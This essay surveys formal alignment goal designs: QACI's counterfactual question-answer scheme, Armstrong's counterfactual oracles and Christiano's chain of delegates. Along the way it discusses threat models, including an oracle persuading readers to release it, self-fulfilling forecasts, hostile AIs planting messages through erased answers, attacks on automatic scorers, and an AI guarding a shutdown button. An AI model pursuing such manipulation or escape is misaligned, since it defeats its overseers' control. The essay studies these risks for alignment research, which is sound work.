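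The factor K(f, g | ξ) is larger for programs with shorter descriptions. Leake and Persson suggest a version in which a description of L bits that takes t steps to write out contributes 1/(2^L × (t+1))². Each additional bit therefore divides the weight by four, rather than by two as in the universal prior. Squaring keeps the total finite. There are 2^L strings of length L, so if each had weight 1/2^L, every length would contribute 1 and the total would be infinite. The universal prior avoids this by leaving out any program that begins with another complete program.

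The factor treats f and g as a single object, so information that both use counts once. The program that takes the world apart and the one that puts it back together need the same information about how a disk stores data, and counting it twice would penalize a good pair. The symbol ξ (xi) stands for further information that several locations can share, such as how to read one laptop's memory out of the physics. If that takes 10,000 bits and each location's date and memory range take another 50, two locations need 20,100 bits separately but 10,100 with a shared ξ. Sharing ξ also makes it more likely that the scheme finds the question and the answer in the same way.

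The remainder τ adds no penalty, however large it is. Leake and Persson don't treat it as a separate choice, because f and the actual world determine it completely. If the formula did penalize τ, a faithful account of everything outside Ada's file would incur a huge penalty, and the forgetful pair would easily score better.

**Nearness in time.** The factor δ(ω) is the weight of the world-state in which f finds the blob, usually counted forwards from the beginning of the universe or from another state the scheme has already located. If weights fall as 1/(n+1)² and f finds the blob both 10 and 1,000 steps after that point, the two states have weights of 1/121 and about one in a million. By Leake and Persson's account, the location function keeps only the states with the highest weight for a given pair of programs, so it drops the later state. They intend this to stop an adversary from capturing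 the location by making its own blobs later. The earlier draft had no such rule and listed matches in the future among the ways it could go wrong.

The shared-history factor S(ω, ω′) measures how much of their past the world-states ω and ω′ have in common. For every possible earlier state ω₁, the formalization multiplies three numbers: the weight of ω₁ in the universe, the weight with which ω₁ leads to ω, and the weight with which it leads to ω′. It then adds up the products. S is large if a single past could easily have led to either state.

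This factor works against the forgetful pair. Suppose that only one earlier state matters, and that from there a random device writes each of the sixteen possible files with equal probability. Ada's notes then read 0010 with probability 0.99 and 0000 with probability 0.001. The actual notes read 0010, so a replacement world with the same notes scores 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as much on shared history as one whose notes read 0000. If forgetting the notes makes the programs two bits shorter, the forgetful pair gains a factor of 16 for simplicity, but the first pair still has about 62 times the forgetful pair's weight.

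The example also shows why the original file should be random. If a random device wrote it a moment ago, the same past could equally have produced other bits, so the altered world could really have occurred. A file that Ada typed herself would work less well, because she would usually have had to be different to type a different text.

Real computers complicate this, since they often store a checksum, a short number calculated from a file to detect errors. A simple g would insert the new file but leave the old checksum, a mismatch that hardly any past would produce. Another pair could leave the checksum out of τ and have g recalculate it. That pair would share more history with the actual world but would need a longer description. Which pair gets more weight depends on the sizes of these two differences, which Leake and Persson do not calculate for a real computer.

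The factor 1/2^n makes the formula an average over all possible replacement strings. Nearly all of these are random noise, while the question the designers want to insert is readable text. The average therefore hardly depends on how much history the world with the readable question shares with the actual one. The check still applies to that question, and a g that treated readable text differently would need extra bits, but the formula has no specific safeguard for this case, which matters most.

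**Running time.** R(g) is the number of steps g takes to build the altered world, and R(f) is the number f takes to read the string back out of it. The formula divides by their sum, so a pair that takes 12,000 steps gets a thousandth of the weight of a pair that takes 12. Penalizing length alone would miss some contrived programs, because a very short program can run for a very long time, for instance by simulating some other world in search of useful bits. The penalty for running time is mild compared with the one for length, since doubling the running time halves the weight, while adding one bit of length cuts it to a quarter.

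The weights usually sum to much less than 1. Leake and Persson use this total to measure the extent to which a universe contains the blob. A universe where only long and slow programs can find the blob gets a small total, so it has little effect on the result.

### Why the penalty grows with the blob

The remaining rival in the eight-cell world is the pair that reads Ada's notes and combines them with 1001. Suppose its programs are exactly as long as the intended ones, apart from the constant. The constant has four bits, which the formula counts once even though both f and g use them. The rival's weight for simplicity is therefore smaller by a factor of (2^4)² = 256. It probably also scores lower on shared history, because it changes notes that the past had largely determined.

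A factor of 256 is not much protection, but four bits is an absurdly short blob. The constant has to turn the wrong cells into the right string, so it needs one bit for each bit of the blob. With a blob of n bits, the factor is 4^n:

| Length of the blob | Factor by which the constant cuts the rival's weight |
|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 |
| 32 bits | About 1.8 × 10^19 |
| One gigabyte | A number with about 4.8 billion digits |

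The intended programs hardly grow. To read a gigabyte instead of four cells, f needs a different start and end address, which takes a few dozen bits. According to Leake, the weighting favors programs that get the blob's complexity from the world over programs that contain it. To get its eight billion bits, the intended f needs only their address on Ada's disk, while the rival has to contain the bits themselves.

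This works only if the constant has no short description. If the blob is random and the wrong cells are unrelated to it, the constant is as random as the blob. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. A blob with a pattern would be much worse. For example, a short program can print a file of a billion zeros, and the file also matches any large enough blank disk without a constant. The penalty also doesn't affect a second true copy of the blob, such as a backup, since a program that reads the copy doesn't need a constant either.

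The shared information ξ could make it easier for a program to use a constant. The scheme also locates other large files, which help it recognize our world, and a character in Leake's dialogue suggests letting ξ draw on the bits in those files. Leake rejects this because programs could then return the files as constants instead of finding them in the world, "which defeats the entire purpose". In the eight-cell world, the same mistake would give f the blob 1011 without f having to specify it. Combining 0000 with 1011 by exclusive or gives 1011, so f could find the blob in any four blank cells.

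## From a stored question to an answer

A QACI query uses the location function twice, first to find the random file on Ada's computer and replace it with a question, and then to find the reply she stores. Suppose a random device writes a one-gigabyte file, b, to her disk on a Monday morning, before anyone has launched the AI. Ada opens it at once. She has agreed to treat any readable text in it as a question, work on the question for about a week (the length Leake suggests) and save an answer in a fixed format.

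On the real Monday, the file is noise, so Ada has no question to answer. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* still gave the AI a real question and a real answer as inputs. The 2023 formalization doesn't use a real answer. It needs only the file and Ada, who would have replied if the file had been different.

In the calculation, the file contains q instead of b. q might be the question "Should the town replace its dam or keep it?" followed by enough zeros to fill a gigabyte. The calculation then uses the laws of physics to work out the future that follows from this altered Monday. In that future, Ada opens the file, reads the question, spends her week on it and saves her answer. The location function then searches that future for the answer she saved.

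The formula sets no deadline, so the week is only an agreement with Ada. Suppose she saves a finished-looking draft on Thursday and a different answer the following Monday. The rule keeps the earliest match for each possible answer, so the later answer doesn't cancel the draft. If weights fall with the square of the elapsed time, the draft gets about (7/3)² = 5.4 times the weight of her final answer. Ada should therefore save only one answer in the agreed format.

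Leake and Persson's sketch of the physics is also loose about what "future" means. It counts a state as lying in the future of the altered Monday if the universe, from its starting point, reaches the altered Monday after some number of steps and that state after a larger number. The formula doesn't require the altered Monday to lead to that state. In a quantum universe, it would also count branches in which the random device wrote something else and Ada never saw q. A finished version would need a stricter rule.

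### Signing the answer

Without some distinguishing mark, the search would return whichever answers are easiest to find. A simple program could read the word "keep", followed by a gigabyte of zeros, into almost any blank disk. Ada therefore has to attach a signature, which she computes with a hash function. Such a function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length that looks random and changes completely if the text changes at all. If π is the text of her answer, she saves:

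Sign(π, q) = Hash(π followed by q), followed by π

Leake and Persson set the length of the hash at 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. They admit that this only feels like enough, and that if it isn't, the whole scheme is fundamentally flawed. The signed answer must be as long as the original file, so a one-gigabyte file leaves Ada about 732 megabytes for her text after the hash.

The calculation searches for b, which is already random, and then replaces it with q. Because it never searches for q, the question needs no signature. The hash still includes q, so Ada's answer to a question about a bridge has a different signature from her answer about the dam, even if she writes "keep" both times.

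In ordinary cryptography, only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature. Here there is no secret key, so anyone who can run the hash can sign any answer to any question. Leake's dialogue suggested hashing the answer together with information closely tied to our own world, but the formalization hashes only the answer and the question, which may be one English sentence and some padding. Such a signature makes the chance of an accidental match negligible, but it is not evidence that Ada wrote the answer.

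The hash also has to take a lot of computation. A signed answer looks random, but it can be described briefly by giving the hash program, the question and the text. A program f could therefore calculate the signed answer, combine it with a blank disk by exclusive or, and so appear to find any answer at all. The penalty for length would do little to stop this, since the program doesn't have to contain the signature, which leaves only the milder penalty for running time to prevent it.

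Leake and Persson therefore require that the hash take too long for the correct versions of f and g to compute. They also require that the AI be unable to compute it by any trick, although people outside the AI can. Their example is a hash that needs a quantum computer, combined with an AI restricted to ordinary hardware. The hash should also resist collisions, meaning that nobody should be able to find two texts with the same signature.

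The requirement about f and g looks very hard to meet. The correct f has to write out τ, the description of everything in the world except the file, which takes at least one step per bit. No conventional computer in Ada's office could run a calculation that long. A usable hash would have to rely on something that her equipment does quickly but an ordinary program can only imitate extremely slowly. Quantum computation is the obvious candidate, but Leake and Persson don't name a function. Leake suggests that a formal condition on f and g might replace the hash, for instance that they be agents trying to locate the blob in the intended way. This would bring back the problem of defining an agent, which blobs were supposed to avoid.

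### Two bodies of data about our world

A random file is a good marker but carries no information about the world it comes from, so Leake and Persson add two very large files, called observations and written μ₁ and μ₂. The designers store μ₁ before the random device writes b, and μ₂ afterwards but before they launch the AI. The files would likely include a full explanation of QACI, the AI's own code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and a copy of a language model. μ₂ would mostly repeat μ₁, with newer material.

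These files are everything the AI sees, because in this version it receives one fixed body of data and chooses one action. They also help the calculation find our world among all the computable ones. The calculation starts at the beginning of a universe and looks for μ₁, then looks for b and μ₂ in the future of μ₁.

To place b between the two files, the formula measures how strongly the moment of μ₂ lies in the future of the moment of b, and how strongly the reverse holds. It keeps only the combinations in which the first number is larger. A character in Leake's dialogue calls this "a bit hacky". In the dialogue, the requirement was that the data identifying the AI should come after the user's answer. The formula only requires μ₂ to come after the question, so the designers themselves have to wait until Ada's week is over.

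Leake and Persson also consider observations far larger than any disk could hold. An observation could be a kind of index, with code that fetches each entry from the internet when the AI looks it up. Each entry would stay the same once fetched, so the AI could treat the whole index as a fixed mathematical object while looking up as much information about the world as it liked. But this would connect the AI to the internet before it has chosen its action, and the characters in the dialogue conclude that security concerns probably rule out the idea.

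### How a week becomes a century

A week is short for deciding what a powerful AI should do, but Ada can extend it by including further queries in her answer. This works because the calculation evaluates her answer as a mathematical expression, in a formal language that the designers choose beforehand. For example, it evaluates "1+2" to 3 and discards "hello", which has no value.

| What Ada writes | What the calculation does with it |
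|---|---|
| A finished function that scores actions | Uses the function |
| A query containing her notes | Returns to the same Monday and gives Ada the notes as her question |
| A query containing a long computation | Puts the result of the computation into Ada's next question |
| Several queries, and one more that compares their answers | Gives each question to Ada separately, then gives her all the answers |
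| Text with no mathematical value | Discards it and considers other answers |

Each query begins on the same Monday with the same Ada, who knows about the other weeks only what she reads in the notes. A century of work would take about 5,200 such weeks, but no Ada would be more than a week older than the real one. This avoids the worry that the person in Christiano's program might not stay sane for a hundred years.

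The drawback is that Ada spends much of every week reading. In 60 hours, at 250 words a minute, she could read about 900,000 words, or roughly five megabytes. The file can hold more than a hundred times that, so her reading time limits how much information passes from one week to the next. Later Adas would have to rely on summaries, indexes and searches that earlier ones had prepared.

She also has unlimited computing power, but only between weeks. During the week she uses the computer in her office. At the end of the week she can ask for the result of a calculation of any size, and the next Ada finds the result in her file. A calculation that never ends could trap the person in Christiano's program, but it doesn't trap Ada, because an expression that never produces a value counts as having none. That answer is lost, but other possible answers remain.

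All the queries have to use the same location. If each new week searched for Ada's file again, with a 1% chance of settling on the wrong place each time, a chain of 100 weeks would have only a 0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of avoiding an error. Leake and Persson therefore pass the location of the question, the universe and the shared information ξ to Ada's mathematics as inputs, so that later queries can reuse them. If the original location is right, the later queries will also use the right one, though the calculation still has to find each answer separately.

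A single bad week can also break a long chain. One character in the dialogue asks what happens if a truck hits the user during one of the weeks. Leake's solution is a large network in which several weeks do the same job and later weeks ignore anything missing or incoherent. Suppose one week in a thousand yields nothing usable. A single chain of 5,200 weeks then has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the end. If each stage instead has three weeks that fail independently, the chance that all three fail at any of the 5,200 stages is about 1 in 190,000.

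The three weeks can't be identical, though. The same question put to the same Ada on the same Monday has the same distribution of answers, so the network gains nothing unless it varies the questions. The remedy also works only for failures that a later Ada can recognize. The same character also asks about ideas that spread because they are catchy, whatever their merits. A mistaken idea that convinced Ada would reach the next stage in coherent notes and would probably convince the next Ada too.

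Ada would realize as soon as she opened the file that she was almost certainly inside a calculation, because a random device practically never writes a gigabyte of English and zeros. Leake's dialogue raises the possibility that this would drive her mad. One character replies that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly anyway, and claims to be one of them. That may be true, but the job would then require the right temperament as well as good judgement.

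### Scoring the AI's actions

The designers fix one opening question, "return a good scoring of actions", instead of asking about the dam directly. Ada's final answer must be a function that gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The calculation puts b, the two observations and the details of the location into her mathematics, and the output is the scoring function.

An action is a string of bits, such as a command for the AI's computer to run. The AI returns one action and halts, and the computer then carries it out. Leake expects the best action to be one that builds and launches a better AI, so in practice Ada's scores would apply to designs for a successor. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* had the user score one action at a time, and its author worried that a person might not know how to give an action a meaningful score. One suggested fix was to show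 the user two actions and ask which was better. In the later version, Ada writes a general rule and can take as many weeks as she needs to work it out.

Leake and Persson also considered asking for a utility function, which would score worlds. They saw no benefit and thought it would only constrain the AI's choice of actions. Scoring actions directly, as in Christiano's Arbital article, leaves Ada to judge their consequences.

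The calculation produces more than one scoring function because it doesn't narrow the possible locations down to one. Each weighted combination of universe, shared information and location yields its own scoring functions, and the calculation has to combine them all into a single score for each action.

Before combining them, it rescales the answers from each location of the question so that their weights add up to 1. Suppose the correct location has a weight of 0.008 and an incorrect one 0.002, but answers are much harder to find from the correct location, so their total weight is 0.001 from there and 0.1 from the incorrect one. Multiplying the weights gives 0.000008 for the correct location and 0.0002 for the incorrect one, which would dominate by 25 to 1. With rescaling, only the locations' own weights matter, so the correct one leads by 4 to 1. Leake includes this step so that Ada is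 free to do complicated things without losing influence when her answers are hard to find.

The simplest way to combine the functions is a weighted average. It works well if the incorrect locations produce noise, but a function that uses the whole scale can defeat a more moderate one:

| Action | Score from the correct location (80% of the weight) | Score from the incorrect location (20%) | Average |
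|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the dam | 0.52 | 0 | 0.416 |
| Keep the dam | 0.50 | 1 | 0.600 |

The AI would keep the dam even though Ada prefers to replace it and her function has four times the weight of the other. Ada can protect herself by giving her favourite action a score of 1 and every other action 0. But then the AI can no longer use her function to find out which of the other actions is nearly as good, and it may need this information if it cannot identify the best one. Leake's suggestions for further work include treating extreme scores as less probable, giving each function a fixed budget of votes to distribute, and something like quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same option uses up more of the budget than the last.

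The alternative in the formalization is to let the functions bargain, as if each were a party to a negotiation. A naive bargain would reward threats, since a party could gain by threatening something terrible unless the others gave way. Leake and Persson point to Rose bargaining, by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, which aims to make threats less effective. They put a question mark next to both the average and the bargain to show they are unsure which to use. The choice matters most if some locations lead to hostile agents instead of noise.

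### What is missing, and what became of the scheme

The largest gap in the formalization is the AI, which it treats as a given program that receives a scoring function and returns an action with a high expected score. Orthogonal described its plan as having two halves, a formal goal and an AI that pursues whatever formal goal it receives. QACI was its best candidate for the goal. Leake deliberately left the AI half out of her dialogue because she thought publishing a way to build such an AI would be dangerous.

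The AI in the scheme also cares only about the score of its output. It has no reason to avoid damaging the world by other routes, such as exploiting a fault in its own hardware, so the designers would have to isolate it completely until it returned its action. Leake's open problems include isolating the AI better, designing one that acts continuously, and making the counterfactual week safe if somebody launches a dangerous AI during it.

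Orthogonal began in 2023 as a non-profit based in Europe. In *Orthogonal*, Leake called QACI the organization's main agenda and expected significant progress within "months to years". The organization thought its plan would save fewer than half of all possible futures, and perhaps fewer than a tenth, but most of those that anyone could save.

A later post by Leake, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, keeps the idea of a past user who deliberates in a loop but does not use blobs. It describes a chatbot that every second outputs its best guess at what this counterfactual user would add to the conversation. The chatbot models the user from the conversation and a probability distribution over the user's beliefs. Leake hoped that such a distribution would be safer than one over all programs, which she treats as a central difficulty in designing any goal of this kind. She also calls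 the mathematics "mostly pseudomath", and the design relies on an imaginary device that finds high-scoring outputs without side effects. The post explores a different way to identify the user but supplies none of the parts that the 2023 formalization lacked.

Public activity seems to have faded after that. In April 2026, Leake's LessWrong author page, under the name carado, listed this post first and showed nothing newer on QACI. A donation page for Orthogonal was still online in March 2026, but its text was Leake's founding text, which described QACI as the main agenda and progress as months to years away. Orthogonal had said that it published mainly on its own website and discussed the research on Discord, so there may be later work that was never posted on the forums.

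The formalization, the dialogue and the later post report no test of any part of the scheme. Some parts would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could list all short pairs of programs for a world of a few dozen cells and check whether the intended location gets the most weight. People could also work on a hard problem in one-week turns, each with only the notes of those before them. Using a different person each week would imitate repeated Adas poorly, but it would show how much understanding survives a hundred handovers.

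## The case for asking about real people and real events instead

The deliberation in Christiano's program and the altered Monday in QACI never take place, so nobody can check an AI's estimate of the answer against the answer itself. Designers could avoid this by asking about something that might really happen. Suppose they write down ten thousand questions for Ada and draw lots. If the draw picks a question, she takes a week off work and answers it without hearing anything from the AI. For each of the other questions, the AI estimates what she would have answered if the draw had picked it.

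Armstrong described the general method in February 2015. It needs a chance event X that the AI cannot manipulate. The designers arrange matters so that whatever they care about depends on X, and they define the counterfactual simply as X = 0. In Ada's case, X = 0 means that the draw picks the dam question, and the AI has to estimate:

P(Ada answers "keep" | X = 0)

This is an ordinary conditional probability. Nobody has to specify which variables to change or how to adjust the rest of the world to match, because a world with X = 0 could have come about by itself. X = 0 only has to be possible, so X = 1 can be almost certain, and Ada may rarely have to take the week off.

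Armstrong suggests that X could be a well-defined chaotic process, a past result that someone has recorded but not yet revealed, or a fact about the AI's own decisions that it cannot find out. The second option uses a stored record. The designers could draw lots in advance and lock the list of results in a safe. The list needs only one secret bit per question, and it doesn't have to mark a place in a mathematical universe, as the blob in QACI does. It must stay secret because if the AI learned that X = 1, it would give X = 0 a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

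*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) contains an alternative that needs no lottery. It defines the answer by what would have happened if the agent had always followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent uses its history h to work out how likely each starting state s is, and then averages over those states:

P(answer | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(answer | s, default policy)

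The paper proves that an agent cannot rig an event defined this way. However, the definition depends on which model supplies these probabilities, and if the agent departs from the default, nobody will observe what the default would have led to. With a lottery, Ada sometimes really answers, and her answers can correct the AI's estimates.

### An oracle whose answers sometimes go unread

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to oracles, whose forecasts can make themselves come true. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade readers to release it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer, but their counterfactual oracle has no reason to, because its designers reward only the answers that nobody reads.

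The oracle first writes down its answer, o, to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit. A random device then decides what happens to the answer. Usually X = 1, in which case the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally X = 0, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. People then never see the answer, but an automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the company to report its profit and scores the forecast. One suitable score is:

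reward = −(F − o)² if X = 0, and 0 if X = 1

This is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle does best by giving its true expectation of F. Only erasures affect the reward, so the best answer is the expected value of F given X = 0. Nobody reads o in those cases, so o cannot influence F.

One company in their simulation would earn 6 without a forecast, and its self-fulfilling forecast was 10.5. If erasures happen 1% of the time, announcing 10.5 gives an expected reward of 0.01 × −(4.5)² = −0.2025, while announcing 6 gives 0. The oracle therefore announces 6. People usually read the forecast, which raises the profit, so the published figure is too low.

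Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 fictional companies whose profits without a forecast ranged from 0 to 25. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. In the simulation, if a company would earn v without a forecast, publishing a forecast of v raises its profit to 1.3v. Even a network that predicted v perfectly would therefore have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts. This would frustrate an investor, but it does no harm in Ada's case, because the designers want to know what she would conclude without hearing the AI's opinion.

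Everitt and colleagues confirm the effect on incentives with a causal diagram that shows the actual world beside the world where the answer goes unread. The oracle's reward depends only on the unread world, so it has no incentive to influence the actual one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the oracle's planning model. This removes the need to hide real answers, but it also removes the real erasures that could be used to check whether the model is right.

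When the oracle's answer goes unread, the designers have to do what they want the oracle to assume they will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people really test the treatment after the answer is erased. *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for good questions to put to oracles, extends this to choosing which of a million research projects to fund. The funders promise that, if they don't see the answer, they will pick two teams at random, support both for a year and compare them. They ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. For the dam, the designers have to promise that Ada's week will really happen if the answer is erased.

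Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that this arrangement amounts to a familiar way of training in machine learning. An erased answer is one that the trainers have selected as a training example. Dai notes that Christiano had described the same method under another name in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. In Christiano's version, people label a random sample of cases while the system is in use, and they choose the sample only after the system has made its decisions. The system therefore can't be careful only on the sampled cases.

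### Where the oracle's protection gives out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* asked how anyone could secure the scorer and the oracle's containment against a superintelligence, but the discussion did not produce a design. The scorer for a yes-or-no verdict can be very simple, which makes it easier to secure. Free text would need a scorer that judges how similar two texts are, which would offer much more to exploit.

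People may also want the erased answer badly enough to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could predict that this would happen and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect users to do it anyway, perhaps in different words. They also point out that two organizations may each have a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle then assumes that its own forecast is hidden but predicts that people will read the other's.

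In the simulated company, profit is 4.2 plus 60% of whatever forecast people read. If one oracle forecasts 6, the other should forecast 7.8. The first should then forecast 8.88, the other 9.53, and so on until both forecast 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. If one draw governed both oracles, so that their answers were always hidden together, both would forecast 6. Rival companies would have to agree to share the draw and include every other oracle that people consult on the same question.

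Events in the unread world can also make the oracle's answer dangerous. An entrant in *Contest* suggested that people promise to spend the week after any erasure writing the most useful message they can to their past selves, and ask the oracle to predict that message. The same entrant noted that a hostile AI could take power during that week and write the message instead. An oracle that predicted it accurately would deliver the hostile text to people in a world where nothing had gone wrong.

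Another participant noted that the hostile AI would have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world to benefit one where the erasure had not happened. One partial precaution from the discussion is to stop using oracles for N days after erasing an answer that looks N days ahead. This prevents messages from travelling back through a series of oracles, but a message can still cross from a single unread period. A hundred-page report from Ada would have plenty of room for such a message, while a reply of "replace" or "keep" has little.

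### Conditioning on an event that almost never happens

Armstrong allowed X = 0 to be very improbable, and Christiano objected to this in the comments on Armstrong's post. Learning that something extremely unlikely has happened is a reason to doubt whatever made it seem unlikely. Suppose X = 0 has a probability of 10⁻⁹ when the random device works, and the AI gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ to a hypothesis on which X is always 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that hypothesis given X = 0 is:

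10⁻⁶ / (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.999

When the AI considers what Ada would say if X were 0, it is therefore thinking almost entirely about worlds where this hypothesis is true. That may be harmless if the hypothesis is that the device has jammed. It matters much more if the hypothesis is that the AI is in a simulation whose builders force X to be 0, since such a world may contain no Ada who thinks about dams. Designers could try to make the AI so confident in its ordinary model that it never considers such hypotheses, but Christiano warned that this quickly leads to strange behaviour too.

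The problem shrinks as X = 0 becomes more likely, but Ada has to do more work:

| Probability of X = 0 if the device works | Probability of the strange hypothesis, given X = 0 | Expected weeks of work for Ada per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 | 100 |

At 1%, she spends about two years on real questions, and the AI can rely on its normal picture of the world. Christiano did not object to conditioning on reasonably likely events, and his own sampling method does this.

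The calculation also depends on what "if X were 0" means. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a later post by Armstrong, distinguishes several readings. On the evidential reading, the AI treats X = 0 as something it has learned, and the figures above apply. On the causal reading, the AI imagines someone intervening to set X to 0. X = 0 is then no evidence about the device, so the strange hypothesis keeps its original probability of 10⁻⁶. This avoids Christiano's objection even when X = 0 is very rare. However, the AI needs a correct causal model of X and its effects, so the meaning of the question again depends partly on the AI's world model.

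Christiano thought a more serious difficulty was how people behave when something nearly impossible happens. In his example, a button sets off explosives that destroy an AI. The button works 99.9999% of the time, but the AI plans as if the explosives will never go off. It therefore plans for what people would do if the button failed, which is probably to panic and turn the machine off anyway. Similarly, if Ada learned that a one-in-a-billion draw had picked her question, she might suspect a fault or a hoax and spend her week investigating.

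Armstrong deals with this in *Humans get different counterfactuals* by adding a more common event that people can't tell apart from the rare one. In his example, a signal that switches on an AI has to pass two gates. The first blocks it 1% of the time and the second with a tiny probability ε, and nobody can tell which gate was responsible. If the signal fails, people assign a probability of about 1 − 100ε to the first gate having blocked it. They have planned for a 1% chance of this, so they stay calm, and they can commit beforehand not to switch the AI on again immediately. The AI still defines its counterfactual as the second gate blocking the signal.

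This helps with the panic but not with the Bayesian problem, because the AI still conditions on an event of probability ε. It also seems unnecessary for Ada. If the designers already run a draw that picks 1% of the questions, they can define the counterfactual by that draw instead of the rarer one.

### Whether the method commits an AI to a decision theory

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in the same comments that the method basically implements causal decision theory, under which an agent judges each action only by its physical effects. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor, Omega, offers the agent two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if Omega predicted the agent would leave the $1,000 alone, and nothing otherwise.

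Suppose Omega's prediction is right when X = 1 but is unrelated to the agent's choice when X = 0. An agent that reasons as if X = 0 will take both boxes, since it gains $1,000 whatever the other box holds. But X is almost always 1, so Omega has foreseen this and the agent gets $1,000 instead of a million.

Armstrong replied that he meant the method for an event, possibly a past one, that could have turned out differently, not for the agent's own decisions. For example, designers might change an AI's goal only if someone presses a button and X = 1, where X is the outcome of such an event. The counterfactual in which the goal stays the same is then X = 0, and the AI gains nothing from guarding the button. Soares had been thinking of an agent that plays against a copy of itself and has to predict what would happen if it cooperated. It is unclear whether the copy's action should change in that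 prediction, and a coin toss doesn't settle that question.

The reply is adequate for Ada's answer, because the condition concerns whether she gets a question, not what the AI chooses. The AI still needs a way to choose its actions once it knows her answer, and Armstrong's method doesn't supply one. For oracles, the feature Soares criticized may even be desirable. Rubi and Johannes want an oracle that ignores every effect of its own predictions, and they describe this as a version of causal decision theory that also disregards the oracle's influence on other agents. They don't know how to train an oracle that reliably does this.

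### A chain of people who choose their successors

A lottery can make it practical to use a week of Ada's time, but not the centuries of reflection that Christiano's program was meant to contain. By December 2021, Christiano had a different way to define such reflection that also relies on real people. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to make an AI report what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a camera it uses. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved, so that the AI honestly answers unambiguous questions that people can understand, and consider how to turn such answers into a goal.

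Ada can judge the next 24 hours, but she may lack the concepts to judge the distant future, and asking the AI how good that future would be is no use because the question is ambiguous. Suppose that under one plan she will have eaten by tomorrow, and under another she will have missed a meal. She can ask the AI about both future versions of herself, check that they really are as they appear, and decide which she would rather trust with the next decision.

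The definition repeats this step many times. From all the people in all the futures that the AI is considering, Ada picks the one she most wants to delegate to, H₁. She will usually pick herself a day later, but she can pick someone wiser, or someone else if she is about to die. H₁ then picks H₂, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. The AI can't ask H₁ directly, so it predicts what H₁ would say. After a very long chain, the AI chooses the action that it predicts the last person, H_limit, would like most. Ada never has to evaluate the far future today, because she defers to people who have had time to understand it.

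Christiano and colleagues call this a rough proposal with several complications. The world isn't deterministic, so each person has to choose a probability distribution over successors, and it isn't obvious how to combine the successors' judgements. A delegate may also find that the AI has left her without food and wish that it had acted differently the day before. In a fuller version, people at every stage would judge both how much they like what is happening and who should decide next.

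Small mistakes could add up over such a chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad choice in ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as reasonable and essentially unavoidable, because how people live today already shapes who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair as long as the AI adds no new kinds of mistake, but it is less reassuring to someone who doubts that ordinary life reliably makes people wiser.

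The AI mainly has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence that could serve many purposes, and use them once people have worked out what they want. It doesn't have to predict the conclusions of people centuries away. In the dam example, it might strengthen the wall to last another thirty years and let Ada make the final choice later. This approach assumes people can accept a world in which AI systems mostly wait, and that keeping people safe and reasonably happy doesn't interfere with gaining influence.

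The people in the chain are real in a weaker sense than the Ada a draw selects, because most of the futures the AI considers will never happen and it only predicts what the people in them would say. Still, they live ordinary lives in worlds the AI could bring about, and each of them has an AI to protect her and is not alone with an infinitely powerful computer.

### Why Christiano changed the definition

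When Dai asked what had been wrong with the 2012 version, Christiano said his basic concern, which Dai had raised at the time, was that an AI might be able to acquire power but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The new version relies on simple predictions about people and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI would have to make anyway, both of which he expects to be easier.

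He also had a concern he described as more minor, that the people in the 2012 program live in conditions very unlike those of real people and might therefore reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Ideally, he wanted everyone in the new process to be indistinguishable from real people, so that nobody would conclude that she existed only to define the AI's goal. Ada in a QACI week would conclude that when she opened her file. People in the chain may still hand a question to a digital process that predicts hypothetical people, but only if they choose to.

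The change also suited ARC's research. The methods it was exploring might elicit facts about the physical world that people can understand, but probably not mathematical facts far too complicated for people to derive. Christiano said the exercise was mainly meant to find out what kinds of answers an alignment scheme would need. He had given up an exact definition for one whose parts looked more usable, but much of the mathematics was still missing.

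### Dai's doubts

Dai doubted that the predictions would be as easy as Christiano hoped, because a series of choices could lead to a person in a very improbable future. If each delegate picked a future with a one-in-ten chance, ten choices would lead to one with a one-in-ten-billion chance. A power-seeking AI has to understand likely futures, but it doesn't need to understand people in such a strange and unlikely one. Armstrong's rare events pose a similar problem, although here the improbability builds up through people's own choices.

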